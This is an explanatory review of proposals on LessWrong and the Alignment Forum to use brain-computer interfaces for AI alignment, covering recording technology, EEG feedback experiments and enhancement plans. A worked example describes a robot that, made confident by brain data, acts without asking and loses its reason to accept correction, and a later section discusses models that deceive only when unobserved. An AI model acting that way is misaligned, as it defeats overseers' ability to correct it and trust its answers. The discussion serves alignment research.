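# Proposals on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum to Use Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Alignment

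## What has been proposed, and what can brain-computer interfaces record?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain, or does both. Most work on BCIs is medical, such as helping paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech. Since 2021, a small group of writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing the risks of advanced AI, has asked whether BCIs could also help with AI alignment. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people want.

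Much of the interest starts from the way developers currently train models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, or scores a single answer. Developers train a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the first model until its answers earn high predicted scores. (In a cheaper variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, another AI model supplies the ratings.) The person's choice or score is the approval signal, and it carries little information, at most one bit for a choice between two answers and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for a score from 1 to 10. Someone who finds an answer accurate but faintly manipulative, and hesitates before choosing it, gives the same signal as someone who liked it at once.

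A brain recording might capture some of the information that the click leaves out, depending on what the devices can record and from where in the brain.

### Three uses, and who proposed them

In a 2021 LessWrong post, the philosopher Robert Long sorted the ideas into three categories, adapting a division from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. Enhancement means using BCIs to make people more capable, for instance with new senses or better reasoning. Merge means joining a human mind and an AI so closely that they act as one. Sam Altman and Elon Musk have both promoted this idea, and Musk's company Neuralink gives it as its purpose. Alignment aid, the subject of Long's post, means using brain data to train or check AI systems, for example as a richer approval signal.

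The three need very different hardware. Enhancement and merge need both reading (recording brain activity) and writing (changing it by stimulation), and Long thought they would require breakthroughs in implant materials and surgery. Alignment aid needs only reading, and Long suggested that devices worn outside the skull might already be good enough to try it.

The literature is small. The LessWrong writer niplav published a sceptical assessment in 2021, the same year as Long's post. Most of the rest dates from 2023. A workshop on neurotechnology and alignment took place that January, followed soon after by the cyborgism agenda, which proposes that people work closely with language models through ordinary software. Three more posts from that year appear under the Alignment Forum's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* tag: "We have to Upgrade" by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, an essay by Beren Millidge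 on BCIs and "modular minds", and an alignment agenda from the company AE Studio. More recently, the LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* asked whether computer copies of human brains could arrive soon enough to reduce the risk from AI, and posts in 2026 again discussed implants for researchers.

### What the devices can read

Three methods record through the scalp without surgery, but none can resolve a single neuron. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the voltage changes that large populations of neurons produce together, mostly near the brain's surface. It takes 250 to 1,000 or more samples a second, but the skull and scalp blur the signal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts its resolution at about a centimetre at best, so each reading combines signals from millions of neurons. Blinks and eye movements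 can produce signals 10 to 100 times larger than the brain's own. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the magnetic fields that accompany the same electrical activity, with similar speed and resolution. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen. These changes follow neural activity over seconds, so fNIRS cannot track a rapid sequence of thoughts.

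Surgeons can open the skull and lay electrodes on the surface of the brain, a method called electrocorticography (ECoG). Its signal is much cleaner than EEG's, but its resolution is a few millimetres at best, so each electrode still picks up a very large number of cells. Recording individual neurons in a living person requires inserting electrodes into the brain tissue. The methods that record the most neurons in animals use microscopes and usually genetic modification to make active cells glow, and Zanichelli and colleagues judge them unusable in people at present.

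The table gives the channel counts that Zanichelli and colleagues report for the main penetrating devices in people.

| Device | Channels | Use in people |
|---|---|---|
| Utah array | 96 | Stays in place for years; usually yields well under 150 separable neurons |
| Neuropixels probe | 384 at a time, from 960 recording sites | 10–20 minutes during brain surgery; up to about 100 neurons at once |
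| Neuralink N1 | 1,024, on 64 flexible threads | Fully implanted and wireless; three participants in the PRIME trial at the time of the 2025 report |

An implant's channel count can differ from the number of neurons it records, because one electrode can pick up several neurons at once or none with a usable signal. Software has to separate the signals when they are mixed. If each N1 electrode recorded exactly one neuron, the implant would cover about one in every 84 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

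The 2026 essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, hosted by MIT, describes a speech implant that used 192 channels to turn a paralysed person's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, with roughly one word in four wrong. The implant read the brain areas that plan and command movement. The essay compares this to repairing a broken wire between intention and action, and says the patient's private thoughts stay out of reach. The speech results are therefore weak evidence that a similar implant could read someone's opinion of an AI's answer, because a person can form that opinion without trying to speak or move.

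The enhancement and merge proposals rely on writing to the brain, which is less advanced and less precise in humans than reading from it. Doctors already use deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode delivers current to a target such as the subthalamic nucleus, to treat Parkinson's disease. The newest versions read a brain rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second and adjust the stimulation's voltage or frequency within about 10 milliseconds, but the stimulation still acts on a whole population of cells. Magnetic stimulation from outside the head is no more selective. In animals, researchers can switch chosen neurons on and off with light after altering the cells' genes, but Zanichelli and colleagues see no way to do this in people yet, for ethical reasons and because both the genes and the light are hard to deliver.

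### The January 2023 workshop

The most systematic attempt to compare the ideas took two hours. Sixteen researchers and specialists met online or in break-out rooms to list ways that neurotechnology might help with alignment, following conversations at a Foresight Institute event in Paris two months earlier. Thiergart and Norman (2023), in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, describe the six clusters that came out:

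- extracting human knowledge and values from large collections of brain recordings
- enhancing people, including alignment researchers
- studying how humans form values, so that AI systems could form theirs in a similar way
- cyborgism
- whole brain emulation, meaning a working copy of a brain in software
- using brain signals as a reward for training AI

Participants then chose break-out rooms, each meant to rank the clusters on one variable: timeline, cost, feasibility or impact on alignment. The clusters that ranked highest for impact also ranked as the least feasible and the slowest to develop. Cyborgism was the exception, ranking as slow and hard but without a large impact. Nobody joined the cost room, so the organisers quickly filled in that ranking themselves, and they advise readers to treat it with caution.

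A ranking like this is a fair record of what some informed people believed on one day and a reasonable way to choose what to examine next, but it is weak evidence about the technologies. The sixteen people were split across three rooms, so only about five judged each variable, and different people judged impact and feasibility. With only six items, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to pass the usual 5% significance test. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. The technology ranked first for impact could be slightly better than the second or a hundred times better, and a funder would need to know which.

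The group that ranked feasibility was told to assume that good enough neurotechnology already existed, and the group that ranked impact was told to assume that each approach succeeded. An idea could therefore score well on feasibility even if it depended on a device that nobody can build. Thiergart and Norman regard slow hardware development as a major risk for the whole field, because AI may advance faster than the devices.

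Cyborgism's low ranking is weak evidence about the software-only version, because the workshop used the word broadly and gave as its example a model that takes recordings of a person's brain as input. One commenter similarly objected that cyborgism has too many possible forms for a single verdict on its feasibility.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) mentions a workshop where brain emulation ranked first for impact and last for feasibility. This may well be the same workshop, so the ranking should not count as a second opinion.

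### How fast recording is improving

If the most valuable ideas need the most neurons, it matters how quickly recording improves. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording plotted 56 studies from five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. They expected recordings of around 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) finds that the forecast has largely held.

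In a comment under the workshop post, Norman used this trend to estimate when electrodes could record a whole brain. Norman assumed that they could record 10,000 neurons "today", a figure Norman called optimistic, and that a mouse brain has 10⁸ neurons and a human brain 10¹¹. The resulting estimates were 2030 for the mouse and 2104 for the human.

Those dates do not follow from the assumptions. The time needed is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, which is log₂(target ÷ start):

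- Mouse: log₂(10⁸ ÷ 10⁴) ≈ 13.3 doublings, and 13.3 × 7.4 ≈ 98 years, or about 2121.
- Human: log₂(10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴) ≈ 23.3 doublings, and 23.3 × 7.4 ≈ 172 years, or about 2195.

The comment's two dates are 74 years apart, which allows ten doublings, the correct number for a brain a thousand times larger. The mistake is in the first step, because only one doubling fits between 2023 and 2030. Reaching a whole mouse brain by 2030 would require starting with about 50 million neurons in 2023.

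The doubling time of 7.4 years is also out of date, though estimates of the current one vary. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about 7 years in its text, but Stevenson has since revised the figure to 6. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) fitted a curve in which progress speeds up and got a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Stevenson reran the analysis with other models and got 4.5 to 5.6. The newest estimate with a described method comes from Mineault and colleagues, who added recent papers to the earlier databases and found 5.2 years for electrodes since 1990. They also think a concerted, well-funded effort could cut the doubling time to 2 years. The next table keeps Norman's starting point of 10,000 neurons in 2023 and changes only the doubling time.

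| Doubling time | Basis | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording's 2011 survey | 2121 | 2195 |
| 6 years | Stevenson's update | 2103 | 2163 |
| 5.2 years | Mineault and colleagues | 2092 | 2144 |
| 3.6 years | xcorr, held constant | 2071 | 2107 |
| 2 years | Target with concerted funding | 2050 | 2070 |

The 5.2-year row is the best supported, but its dates are probably still too early. Mineault and colleagues expect electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons to become commonplace only in 2035, and counting from then moves the dates to about 2104 and 2156. The trend also follows the largest recordings in the field, which come mostly from animals, while the devices now in people record hundreds of neurons or fewer. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) points out that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different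 things as methods have multiplied, so a single line through all the points obscures differences between them.

Optical imaging is improving much faster, with a doubling time of 1.6 years, and can already follow about a million neurons in a mouse. If that rate held, it would cover the whole mouse brain in roughly a decade. But tissue scatters light, which limits imaging of single cells to the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain.

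These dates are not forecasts, because a trend that has held for roughly six decades may not hold for another twelve decades. Zanichelli and colleagues consider complete single-neuron recording of a human brain permanently out of reach. The extrapolation matters mainly for whole brain emulation, since an approval signal would not require recording every neuron and might not require recording individual neurons at all.

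### The butcher number

Electrodes also kill cells during insertion, which would remain a problem even if the trend were much faster. The neuroscientist Markus Meister's "butcher number" is the number of neurons a device destroys for each one it records. Norman puts it at about 200 for a Utah array and about 2.5 for a Neuropixels probe.

This loss of neurons may be tolerable for a small implant. Recording 1,000 neurons would destroy about 2,500 others with Neuropixels and 200,000 with Utah arrays, out of the brain's 86 billion. Trying to record a whole brain this way would kill the person and still miss most of the neurons. If a device destroys b neurons for each one it records, the recorded share is 1 ÷ (1 + b) once every neuron has been either recorded or destroyed. That share is 29% for Neuropixels and 0.5% for the Utah array. Recording every neuron requires a butcher number (b) of zero,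 and Norman doubts that electrodes can reach zero while still distinguishing single neurons.

The alternatives that Thiergart and Norman favour do less damage but record at lower resolution or shallower depths. Scattering limits optical methods. Ultrasound travels well through soft tissue, but its ordinary resolution is about 100 microns, and a cube of cortex that wide holds dozens of neurons. Researchers are working on higher-resolution versions. A commenter who accepted Norman's case against electrodes asked whether any method could write to more than 100,000 neurons, since the enhancements they found most promising would need to read and write at that scale.

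## Could brain signals give an AI better feedback than ratings do?

Long's 2021 post set out three ways to use brain recordings when training an AI. Most of them came from conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Long guessed that even toy experiments with EEG or fNIRS would teach researchers a lot. Several groups have since run experiments of this kind, usually for other purposes, such as controlling robots or helping people who cannot speak.

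### Three uses for the recordings

The first use of brain data is in imitative amplification, where a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and passing some of them to copies of an AI model. Developers then train the model to imitate the resulting answers, and repeat the process with the improved model. Long suggested training the model to predict the person's brain data as well as their words. A model that learns from words alone might produce the right sentences using concepts that no human has, and Long hoped that matching brain activity would push it towards human ways of thinking. In another version, the model receives the brain data as an input and imitates only the words. Hubinger called this tricky because developers would first have to work out how to get the data into the model.

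Training on scalp recordings would probably push a model only weakly towards human thinking, because the recordings are so coarse that many different ways of thinking could fit them. A model could also learn to predict the recorded voltages with one part of its network and choose its words with another.

The second use is a richer approval signal, which could serve two training methods. In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning model. In approval-based amplification, a person again gets help from copies of the model, but scores the model's answers instead of writing answers for it to imitate. In either method, a brain recording might supplement the verdict or score by showing that the person found an argument evasive or stopped following it halfway through.

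Value learning, the third use, means inferring what people value from data about them. Behaviour alone often fits several explanations. Someone who buys cigarettes every day may value smoking, or may wish they could stop. Brain data might rule out some of these explanations, and Long thought this could help even if nobody can read values directly from the brain. But Long found it hard to say more without a detailed theory of how the brain represents value.

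*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists more ambitious proposals. One is to search unlabelled recordings for "value spaces". Another is to measure well-being across humanity with widely available devices. In a third, an AI would test people's reactions to hypothetical actions and learn from them as they happen.

### Matching signals to feelings

In a comment on Long's post, the researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that a BCI could supply many scores for an answer at once, such as 4 out of 10 for approval, 7 for funny, 2 for exciting and 1 for gross. Few people could report 15 such scores by introspection, though Byrnes had no opinion on whether having them would help with alignment.

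Researchers would first have to establish which brain signal corresponds to which feeling, a problem called grounding. The obvious method is to show a person embarrassing, disgusting and funny things, and match each brain recording to the feeling they report. Byrnes thought this sounded about right. Different reactions should involve different structures beneath the cortex, such as the small cell groups of the hypothalamus, so a good enough device could tell them apart. But scalp devices read poorly from deep in the brain, where several of the relevant areas lie, and Byrnes wondered whether skin conductance and fleeting facial expressions might work better.

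This method also makes the decoder depend on self-reports, which it is supposed to improve on. A calibrated decoder could still be useful, because it would keep working when the person is not reporting anything. But researchers could not easily check a decoded feeling that people cannot report. Another commenter pointed out that imitation might avoid the problem, since a model can learn to predict raw signals without anyone knowing what they represent.

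### How much information does half an hour yield?

Hubinger suggested estimating how much meaningful data a person produces in 30 minutes with a BCI, compared with 30 minutes of just typing. The following figures illustrate this comparison using assumed values.

- **Typing:** 40 words a minute for 30 minutes gives 1,200 words, or roughly 7,000 characters. English is predictable enough that each character carries about one bit, so the total is about 7,000 bits.
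- **EEG:** 64 channels × 256 samples a second × 16 bits × 1,800 seconds ≈ 470 million bits.

The EEG file is more than 60,000 times larger, but most of it is irrelevant to approval. It contains blinks, muscle activity, electrical noise and whatever else the brain was doing. A better measure is how much a decoder's output reveals about the person's judgement. If the person approves half the time and a yes-or-no decoder is right with probability p in both cases, each judgement yields

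1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The table's assumed rate of one judgement every 28 seconds and the 81% accuracy figure both come from an EEG experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

| Signal | Bits per judgement | Bits in 30 minutes (64 judgements) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder that is right 67% of the time | 0.09 | 5–6 |
| Decoder that is right 81% of the time | 0.29 | 19 |
| Yes-or-no click | up to 1 | up to 64 |
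| Rating from 1 to 10 | up to 3.3 | up to 213 |

On these numbers, asking people is much better than decoding their brains, but brain signals could still be better in some circumstances. People rarely rate answers during ordinary use, whereas a headset could record a reaction to every answer. Pooling results from several people would also help. If 11 people's decoders were each right 67% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right about 88% of the time. Byrnes's 15 scores would change the comparison most, since 15 ratings from 1 to 10 could carry up to 50 bits, but only if a decoder could read them accurately and the scores did not overlap.

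### Experiments with text and images

In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) trained a language model on preferences inferred partly from EEG. They used existing recordings of 12 people reading roughly 400 sentences from film reviews and trying to work out whether each was positive, negative or neutral. They paired the sentences, counted the positive one in each pair as preferred, and trained a decoder to identify it from the text and the EEG. They then used the decoder's choices as feedback to train GPT-2-large, a small, old language model, to write positive reviews.

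The decoder was right 82.9% of the time with EEG and text, 79.3% with text alone, and 75.4% when random noise replaced the EEG. The EEG therefore added 3.6 percentage points, but most of the accuracy came from the text. Harada and Oseki next compared three versions of GPT-2-large, one trained on EEG-based feedback, one on explicit human ratings and one on text-only AI feedback. GPT-4o judged which reviews were more positive, and the EEG version did about as well as the others or slightly better. Human ratings existed for only 47 sentences, so the comparison used 506 pairs that repeated the same few sentences many times.

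This result is weak evidence that EEG can replace ratings. The decoder learned from explicit labels, and text-only feedback did about as well. The labels also recorded whether a sentence was positive, not whether the reader approved of it. After training, the model often turned the opening of a scathing review into praise, which counted as success here but would be a fault in most other settings.

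*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* tested whether EEG could improve existing reward models, which predict human preferences. Researchers recorded EEG from 21 people as they compared pairs of answers from models that handle both images and text. Real EEG predicted preferences better than noise did, but adding it to the reward models did not improve their predictions. EEG may have helped Harada and Oseki because their baseline was weaker. Their text-only decoder was trained on a few hundred sentences, whereas an existing reward model has usually learned from many more human judgements, which leaves less for EEG to add.

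*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest accuracy for decoding satisfaction. Ten people each judged 130 AI-generated images as satisfactory or not while wearing a 64-channel EEG cap, and the best decoder was right 80.7% of the time. It used a two-second window ending 0.3 seconds before the person pressed the button, which reduces the chance that it was detecting the finger movement. However, each person judged every image twice, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the trials in which the two answers differed. A richer approval signal would be most valuable in those trials, where the person is hesitant or torn.

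Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder to trigger retries. If it detected dissatisfaction, another AI model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the image generator tried again. For GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images people found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%. The comparison was with the first image, so some of the gain may have come from having more attempts. A fair test would compare retries triggered by EEG with retries triggered by a button press and with random retries. The procedure also left the image generator's weights unchanged, so it did not test whether EEG is a good training signal.

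### Experiments with agents and robots

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded fNIRS from 25 people and excluded two from the analysis. The participants watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. When they watched, a software agent played well until a random point, when it began choosing bad actions. The researchers then used classifiers to try to infer from the recordings how well the agent was performing.

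The F1 score, averaged across people, was 67% for two levels of performance and 46% for three, where guessing would give 50% and 33%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. The scores fell to about chance or below when a classifier was tested on a person whose data it had not been trained on. Calibrating it with about 20% of the new person's data raised these low scores by 17% and 41% in relative terms. After calibration, the two-level scores ranged from 52% to 57%.

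Santaniello and colleagues did not train any agent on the signal, but present the work as a first step towards doing so. Their labels describe the agent's performance, and nobody asked the participants to rate it moment by moment. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting surprise at a crash, or the extra effort of controlling a failing lander, without detecting approval.

Robotics researchers have gone further with error-related potentials, which are brief EEG responses that occur when a person notices a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that these responses are involuntary, so a person can give feedback without interrupting the task. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim (2025) used them as an extra reward when training a robot arm to handle objects around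 obstacles. The arm learned faster than it did with a sparse reward alone, and the method still worked when Kim tested it on people whose data had not been used to train the decoder.

Kim's result is evidence that a brain signal can improve training. But a sparse reward gives a robot very little guidance, so almost any reasonable extra feedback during the task could help. The experiment does not show whether EEG works better than a person pressing a button whenever the robot makes a mistake.

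### When more data makes an AI harder to correct

Another commenter on Long's post warned that some AI designs become less safe as they learn more about people. The commenter's example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the robot has to infer them from what the person does. The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to let the person stop it, because being stopped is evidence that it was about to do something unwanted.

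Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and the robot considers both equally likely. Acting without asking is worth 0 on average. Asking first is worth 5, because the person will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad. Now suppose brain data makes the robot 99% sure the action is good. Acting is then worth 9.8 and asking 9.9, so the robot will act without asking if the time or annoyance of asking outweighs the 0.1 difference. That is harmless if the robot's confidence is justified, but if it has misread the brain data, it will be wrong and will also have lost its reason to accept correction.

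The commenter concluded that researchers need value-learning methods with a principled argument for why more data leads to better outcomes, and that brain data could be a good way to test such methods. The worry matters more for future devices than for current ones, because a decoder that is right 67% or even 81% of the time cannot by itself give a robot 99% confidence.

### Would an AI find values in the brain, and does it need to?

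Value learning could also fail if the brain has no separate store of values to read. A person's values may depend on memories, habits and emotions spread across many systems, and may change depending on what the person is asked. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's more hopeful view that the brain has two parts. One learns from experience, and the other is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and rewards that guide the learning. If Byrnes is right, the hardwired part is a more definite target for research. But it would still not contain a person's considered views on, say, honesty or animal welfare, which would depend on what the learning part had learned from those rewards.

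In *Brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI*, niplav rejects the premise that alignment is hard because AI models would struggle to understand human values. Current language models can already describe those values in detail. If the hard part is getting a model to act on what it understands, more data about values will not solve it. This objection is strongest against value learning. An approval signal is meant to change what a model does, so it could still help train a model that already understands people well.

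### AI feedback and cheaper signals

An attendee of a later Foresight Institute workshop, commenting on the write-up of the January 2023 one, suggested more modestly that a crude signal of human disgust or fear might be more trustworthy than RLAIF, especially if it came from many different people. The attendee thought simple EEG might be enough, or even skin conductance from a smartwatch, and noted that researchers could test this with existing technology.

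So far the evidence is mixed. In Harada and Oseki's experiment, EEG-based feedback did about as well as AI feedback. The EEG in *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* carried more information about people's own preferences than about labels from an AI, which suggests that it picks up something specific to the human judge. Neither result shows that the signal is more trustworthy. To test that, researchers would have to check whether people's reactions expose answers that fool an AI rater, such as confident falsehoods or flattery. Involuntary reactions can't reveal errors that a person misses, such as a subtle bug in a program. A model could also learn to avoid provoking disgust while doing something harmful.

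The attendee's mention of a smartwatch raises the question of whether the brain is the right place to measure. Long had already listed facial expressions, pupil dilation, heart rate and skin conductance as alternatives. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues collected mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze from 59 online workers as they read AI answers to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. When Chang and colleagues used the feedback to train eight language models, the relative improvement in answer quality nearly tripled.

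That gain of 9 percentage points is larger than the 3.6 points that EEG added in Harada and Oseki's decoder, but the tasks and baselines differ too much for a direct comparison. A better test would record both kinds of signal from the same people and measure how much EEG improves a decoder that already has the gaze data. The recordings that Harada and Oseki used already include eye tracking, so researchers could start with those.

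### Do concepts such as deception need checking in human brains?

In *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment*, Milan Cvitkovic proposed using brain data to check the concepts that alignment researchers rely on. *Discovering latent knowledge in the human brain part 1*, a later post, applies his idea to lying. To lie is, roughly, to say something you believe is false, so a lie detector for AI needs a definition of belief that researchers can use to find beliefs inside a model. The post argues that because the concept of belief comes from human minds, researchers should check that their definition correctly identifies beliefs in human brains, where they can also ask the person what they believe.

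The post proposes doing this with contrast-consistent search, a method for finding signs of belief in language models. Researchers record a model's internal activity for a statement and its negation, such as "cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals". Without labeling which is true, they search for a simple readout of that activity that gives one version a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. In language models, such readouts have tracked the truth even when the model's own answers were false. The post suggests trying the same search on high-resolution fMRI scans, which track blood oxygen throughout the brain. Researchers could also ask people to lie and check whether the readout still works. If it doesn't, AI lie detectors that developers have tested only on honest answers might also fail on lies.

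Joseph Emerson, replying to Cvitkovic, questioned whether alignment needs definitions from human cognition. Emerson suggested that researchers could define deception by its effects, as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and then change whatever inside the model produces that behaviour. For example, a model that answers a question correctly in one context and falsely in another might be lying, or it might be playing a character who gives false answers. A behavioural definition covers both cases, but one based on human lying could miss the second. Emerson was not fully convinced and asked Cvitkovic for counterarguments. Another commenter accepted that neuroscience matters but thought theories of how the brain makes decisions mattered more than better recordings.

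A behavioural definition of deception seems sufficient for deciding what to train a model not to do. It is less useful for a model that deceives only when nobody can catch it, because researchers would have to look for signs of deception inside the model. But they can test their detectors without human brains, by training models to deceive in known ways and checking whether the detectors catch it. Brain scans would show whether a method also works on a very different kind of mind. That would be useful evidence, but it probably isn't needed to build a lie detector.

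## Could implants make researchers and overseers capable enough, soon enough?

Other writers want to use implants to enhance people rather than to get better feedback from them. The implants would either make alignment researchers better at research or help an overseer keep up with an AI that thinks much faster than any human. Either use would help only if suitable implants arrive before people lose control of AI.

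### Upgrading people before losing control

Jed McCaleb's *We have to Upgrade* (2023) makes the bluntest case for enhancement. McCaleb thinks that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, or AGI) is inevitable, and that unenhanced humans will lose control soon after it arrives. Alignment might hold for a while, but McCaleb doubts it would last in a system far smarter than its makers. Even if it did, the worst people would have much more power. McCaleb concludes that people need to become superintelligent, and that BCIs are a step towards this.

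McCaleb estimated that AGI was 3 to 4 years away and that people would lose control 2 to 3 years after that. An upgrade would take about 15 years, with "very big error bars". Counting from 2023, people would lose control around 2029, about nine years before the upgrade was ready in 2038. McCaleb hoped that funding, more researchers and help from AI could speed up the upgrade, and that slower AI progress could help close the gap.

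Several commenters thought the gap was wider. One put the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero, because nobody has a working prototype even in chimpanzees, and one would need about that long to get through human testing. Another had left a neuroscience PhD after coming to think that substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away. This commenter agreed with much of McCaleb's argument but thought extra effort would do more to delay the loss of control than to speed up enhancement. If so, McCaleb's reasoning implies that work on delay should come first.

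AE Studio, a software consultancy, changed its plans for similar reasons. It set out in 2016 to spend its profits on BCIs that would make people capable enough to solve problems such as alignment. By December 2023 it expected powerful AI sooner, so it decided to expand its direct work on alignment. It kept a version of the old plan on a list of ten research ideas, proposing to use advanced AI to speed up BCI research and then use the BCIs to make human alignment researchers much more capable. AE Studio suggested that this might be safer than handing alignment research to AI, because making people more capable doesn't carry the same risks as making AI more capable.

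That plan needs an AI that is good enough to transform implant research but not yet out of control. Even if laboratory work went faster, people would still need time for surgery, recovery and training.

### An outside network that learns from the brain

The most detailed plan is in a 2026 sequence of LessWrong posts. Its author wants to produce people 3 to 6 standard deviations beyond today's most capable humans at the kinds of thinking that bear on existential risk. Such a person might carry out what the author calls a pivotal act, a decisive protective step such as negotiating a pause in AI development or finding a mathematical description of an AI that accepts correction.

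One design connects the brain to an artificial neural network on an outside computer, which would work like extra cortex:

1. Very dense electrodes on the brain's surface record activity and send it to the computer through optical fibres.
2. The implant picks up the error signals that the brain uses to adjust its own connections. The outside network uses the same signals to adjust itself.
3. The network stimulates the cortex with its results, in the patterns that neurons already use among themselves.
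4. Drugs temporarily restore some of the flexibility of an infant's brain, so that the person can learn to use the new signals.

The author expects this to take under 12 months once the hardware is in place, because artificial networks learn much faster than a human brain, which needs at least 12 years to reach the frontier of a field. That argument applies only to the artificial part of the system. The brain still has to learn what the network's signals mean, and nobody has shown that drugs would make an adult brain learn this in a year.

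The second step also depends on finding the error signals, which neuroscientists have not yet done. The author suggests several places to look, including electrical pulses that travel backwards through a neuron's branches, the cells that inhibit other neurons, and the supporting cells called glia. But the author also says the signals may be too subtle to find in time, and a later post in the sequence describes finding the right learning rule as very hard.

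The hardware is also far off. The author wants a few hundred million connections, whereas Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 channels. Reaching 300 million would take about 18 doublings, or 94 years at the 5.2-year doubling time for electrode recordings. The author doesn't expect to wait for that trend and thinks chipmakers could already produce the electrodes. The author considers moving the data and removing the heat harder problems. Solving them would probably require cables and cooling pipes through the skull, which the author doubts US regulators would approve. Norman is more pessimistic about the electrodes themselves because they destroy neurons.

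### Passing thoughts between people

*Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy* (2026), by the same author, proposes connecting people to each other so that an expert could share an understanding of a subject without putting it into words. The author would bet on learning most of modern algebraic topology from a mathematician this way in a week instead of a year.

Training would begin with one person in a virtual reality headset and a suit that simulates touch. A model would learn which brain activity goes with which sight or sensation, and how to reproduce that activity by stimulation. It would then learn to predict what the person was about to say or write, first one second ahead and eventually ten or more. The author expects this stage to take a few months and thinks it is where the whole approach is most likely to fail.

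Two people would then connect through a shared translator and talk while also sending each other thoughts. Talking would let them notice and correct mistakes, such as when one sends the structure of paraxanthine and the other receives it as caffeine, a similar molecule. Both they and the translator would improve as a result. The author expects the connection to carry more than speech does after about four months. In the most extreme cases, after about a year, the pair would be better described as one mind than two.

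The author gives these estimates, all of which assume that the hardware exists:

| Outcome | Author's estimate |
|---|---|
| The approach works at all | About 55% |
| A linked group of ten could carry out a pivotal act | About 30% |
| Safeguards prevent immediate hallucinations and psychosis | About 75% |
| Safeguards also prevent psychosis that develops over time, if they prevent the immediate kind | About 80% |

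Multiplying the last two figures gives a 60% chance that the safeguards work, leaving a 40% chance that they fail. The 30% chance of a pivotal act assumes that suitable hardware arrives in time. If the hardware had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of a pivotal act would fall to 3%.

The author had presented the training method as a pessimistic case that used only algorithms already replicated by mid-2026. The commenter Ninety-Three asked whether anyone had decoded speech seconds before a person spoke. The author cited a study with 45% accuracy for decoding speech in advance and 68% for decoding it as it happened. Ninety-Three replied that the 68% came from a test in which the decoder chose among ten phrases of about four words, and the participant had been told which one to say. The author admitted misreading how the decoder worked and promised to correct the post.

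The author still expected better hardware to solve the problem, citing another study in which 256 electrodes gave about 76% accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. But the decoder in that study worked on speech as people attempted it. In the ten-phrase test, participants already knew their phrase, so a decoder could succeed early by detecting a prepared response. Neither study shows that a device can read a thought before a person has put it into words, which the telepathy plan requires.

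### What would a connection add to thinking?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has written about several ways to increase human intelligence, raised a more basic objection in a LessWrong discussion. Benson-Tilsen could think of many impressive uses for a good BCI, but saw no compelling case that connecting a brain to a computer would make it much better at solving philosophical problems. Benson-Tilsen argued that programmers haven't worked out how to build intelligence, which evolution in some sense has, so whatever they attach to a brain will probably help less than adding more of what evolution made.

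Benson-Tilsen made exceptions for adding connections within a brain and for linking several people. The telepathy plan is therefore one of the few to which this objection doesn't apply, although Benson-Tilsen expected both kinds of connection to be technically difficult and limited in capacity. Even if it worked, adding connections within a brain may not help much. In *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022), Benson-Tilsen suggests that adults may already have unused connections they could draw on, or may lack good ways of thinking rather than hardware. The post also gives a reason to doubt the second suggestion. Differences in intelligence are partly inherited, and the inherited differences presumably come from the brain's structure.

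Another participant answered that engineers could copy evolution's work. The cortex contains many similar groups of 80 to 100 neurons, and a small artificial network might stand in for each group. Since a skill such as mathematics relies mostly on particular areas, enlarging about 5% of the brain tenfold might be enough. The participant also cited an estimate that a typical pair of areas in the same hemisphere shares only about 6,200 long-distance fibres, so linking areas might not need enormous capacity. The answer is reasonable in principle, but it assumes that a larger mathematics area would produce better mathematics, which nobody has tested.

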